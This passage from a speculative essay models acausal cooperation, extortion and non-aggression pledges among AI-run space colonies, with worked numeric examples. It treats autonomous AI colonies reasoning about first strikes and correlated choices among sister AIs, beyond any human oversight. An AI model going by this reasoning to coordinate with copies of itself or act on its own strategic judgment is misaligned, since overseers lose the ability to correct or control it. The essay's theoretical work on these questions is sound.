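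Critch's *Acausal normalcy* is more specific. It proposes norms that protect boundaries, which would rule out most first strikes. But a norm that allowed the strong to take what they wanted might also spread without contact. Critch would need to show why respect for boundaries is more likely to spread.

Civilizations that can cooperate by predicting each other might also be able to threaten each other. Oesterheld distinguishes cooperation between similar reasoners from acausal trade, in which each side has a detailed model of the other and acts on what the model does. A distant civilization could predict that a colony would give in to a certain threat, and prepare to carry it out against something the colony cares about. Treutlein notes that explicit threats have no place in evidential cooperation, but that they may matter for the same reason bargaining does. In his model, if players choose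 their fallback actions to pressure others, the resulting deal can be worse for some players than no deal.

One reply is that evidential reasoning also counts against making threats, because a civilization that threatens others has evidence that others will threaten it. This argument is weaker than the one against striking. In the earlier extortion example, the rival gained 7 systems on average and the colony lost 14, so a civilization equally likely to be on either side would refrain only if *δ* were above 7/14, or 0.5, which is ten times the threshold in the first example. Designers would do better to have seeds ignore threats from anyone who has not contacted them. A distant threatener with an accurate model of the seed would then have nothing to gain.

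### Neighbours and civilizations out of reach

A neighbour the colony may later meet can retaliate, observe the colony's record and tell others about it. These possibilities give the colony ordinary causal reasons for restraint, which are usually easier to estimate than the correlation between two minds. The evidential argument adds most before the two sides have learned much about each other.

Civilizations forever out of the colony's reach cannot retaliate against it or reward a good reputation, so the evidential argument matters only if the colony's goals extend to places it can never visit. They do if it wants the universe to contain many flourishing civilizations, but not if it wants only its own lineage to survive. For a colony with the wider goal, sparing a weak neighbour would be evidence that others far away are sparing theirs, even if nobody observes or repays its restraint.

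A commenter on Jordan Stone's post about interstellar travel suggested that acausal trade might replace the communication that governments normally need to control distant colonies. Stone doubted that anyone could be confident enough in acausal trade to rely on it for long-term safety, and saw a good argument for expecting spacefaring civilizations to eliminate each other instead. His caution is reasonable for disasters like vacuum decay, because one civilization could still destroy everybody even if evidential cooperation made peace more common among a billion civilizations.

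### Making, keeping and believing the pledge

The argument is strongest for making the pledge, because designers choose before they know how strong their colonies will be. Suppose only the stronger side in an encounter can strike, and a future colony is equally likely to be on either side. A rule to spare the weaker side gives up 2.5 on average, half of the 5 that a strike would gain. If adopting the rule raises the chance that other designers have adopted a similar one by *δ*, that evidence is worth 50*δ*, so the rule is worthwhile if *δ* is above 0.05. The relevant correlation is between designers on different worlds, because a colony that refrains only because its makers left it no choice provides no further evidence about how anyone reasons.

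The evidential argument is a reason for designers to build the non-aggression rule into their AI, but not to announce it. If a designer only pretends to adopt the rule, that is evidence that others are pretending too.

The argument gives a colony less reason to keep the pledge once it knows that it is stronger than its neighbour. Striking would gain it 5 units, and sparing the neighbour would no longer be evidence about whether the neighbour will spare it. Its sister colonies give it a better reason. Suppose a colony that breaks the pledge gains 5 units but makes aliens more hostile, so that each of its 999 sisters loses 0.01. If all the colonies run the same AI and face the same choice, a colony that breaks the pledge should expect its sisters to break it too, and to lose about 10 units as a result. That is enough to deter it even if it cares only about itself. This reason weakens as the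 colonies' designs drift apart and their choices become less correlated, but a pledge that the colony could not break would not depend on that correlation.

The argument is a weak reason to believe another civilization's pledge. A rival's own commitment never to attack first gives it some evidence that others have made the same commitment. If this evidence raised its confidence from 50 to 60 per cent, that would still be below Ou's threshold of 70 per cent. The evidence would be decisive only for a rival that was already close to trusting the other side. A rival that has made the commitment also risks wrongly assuming that strangers are like it, which would benefit a berserker.
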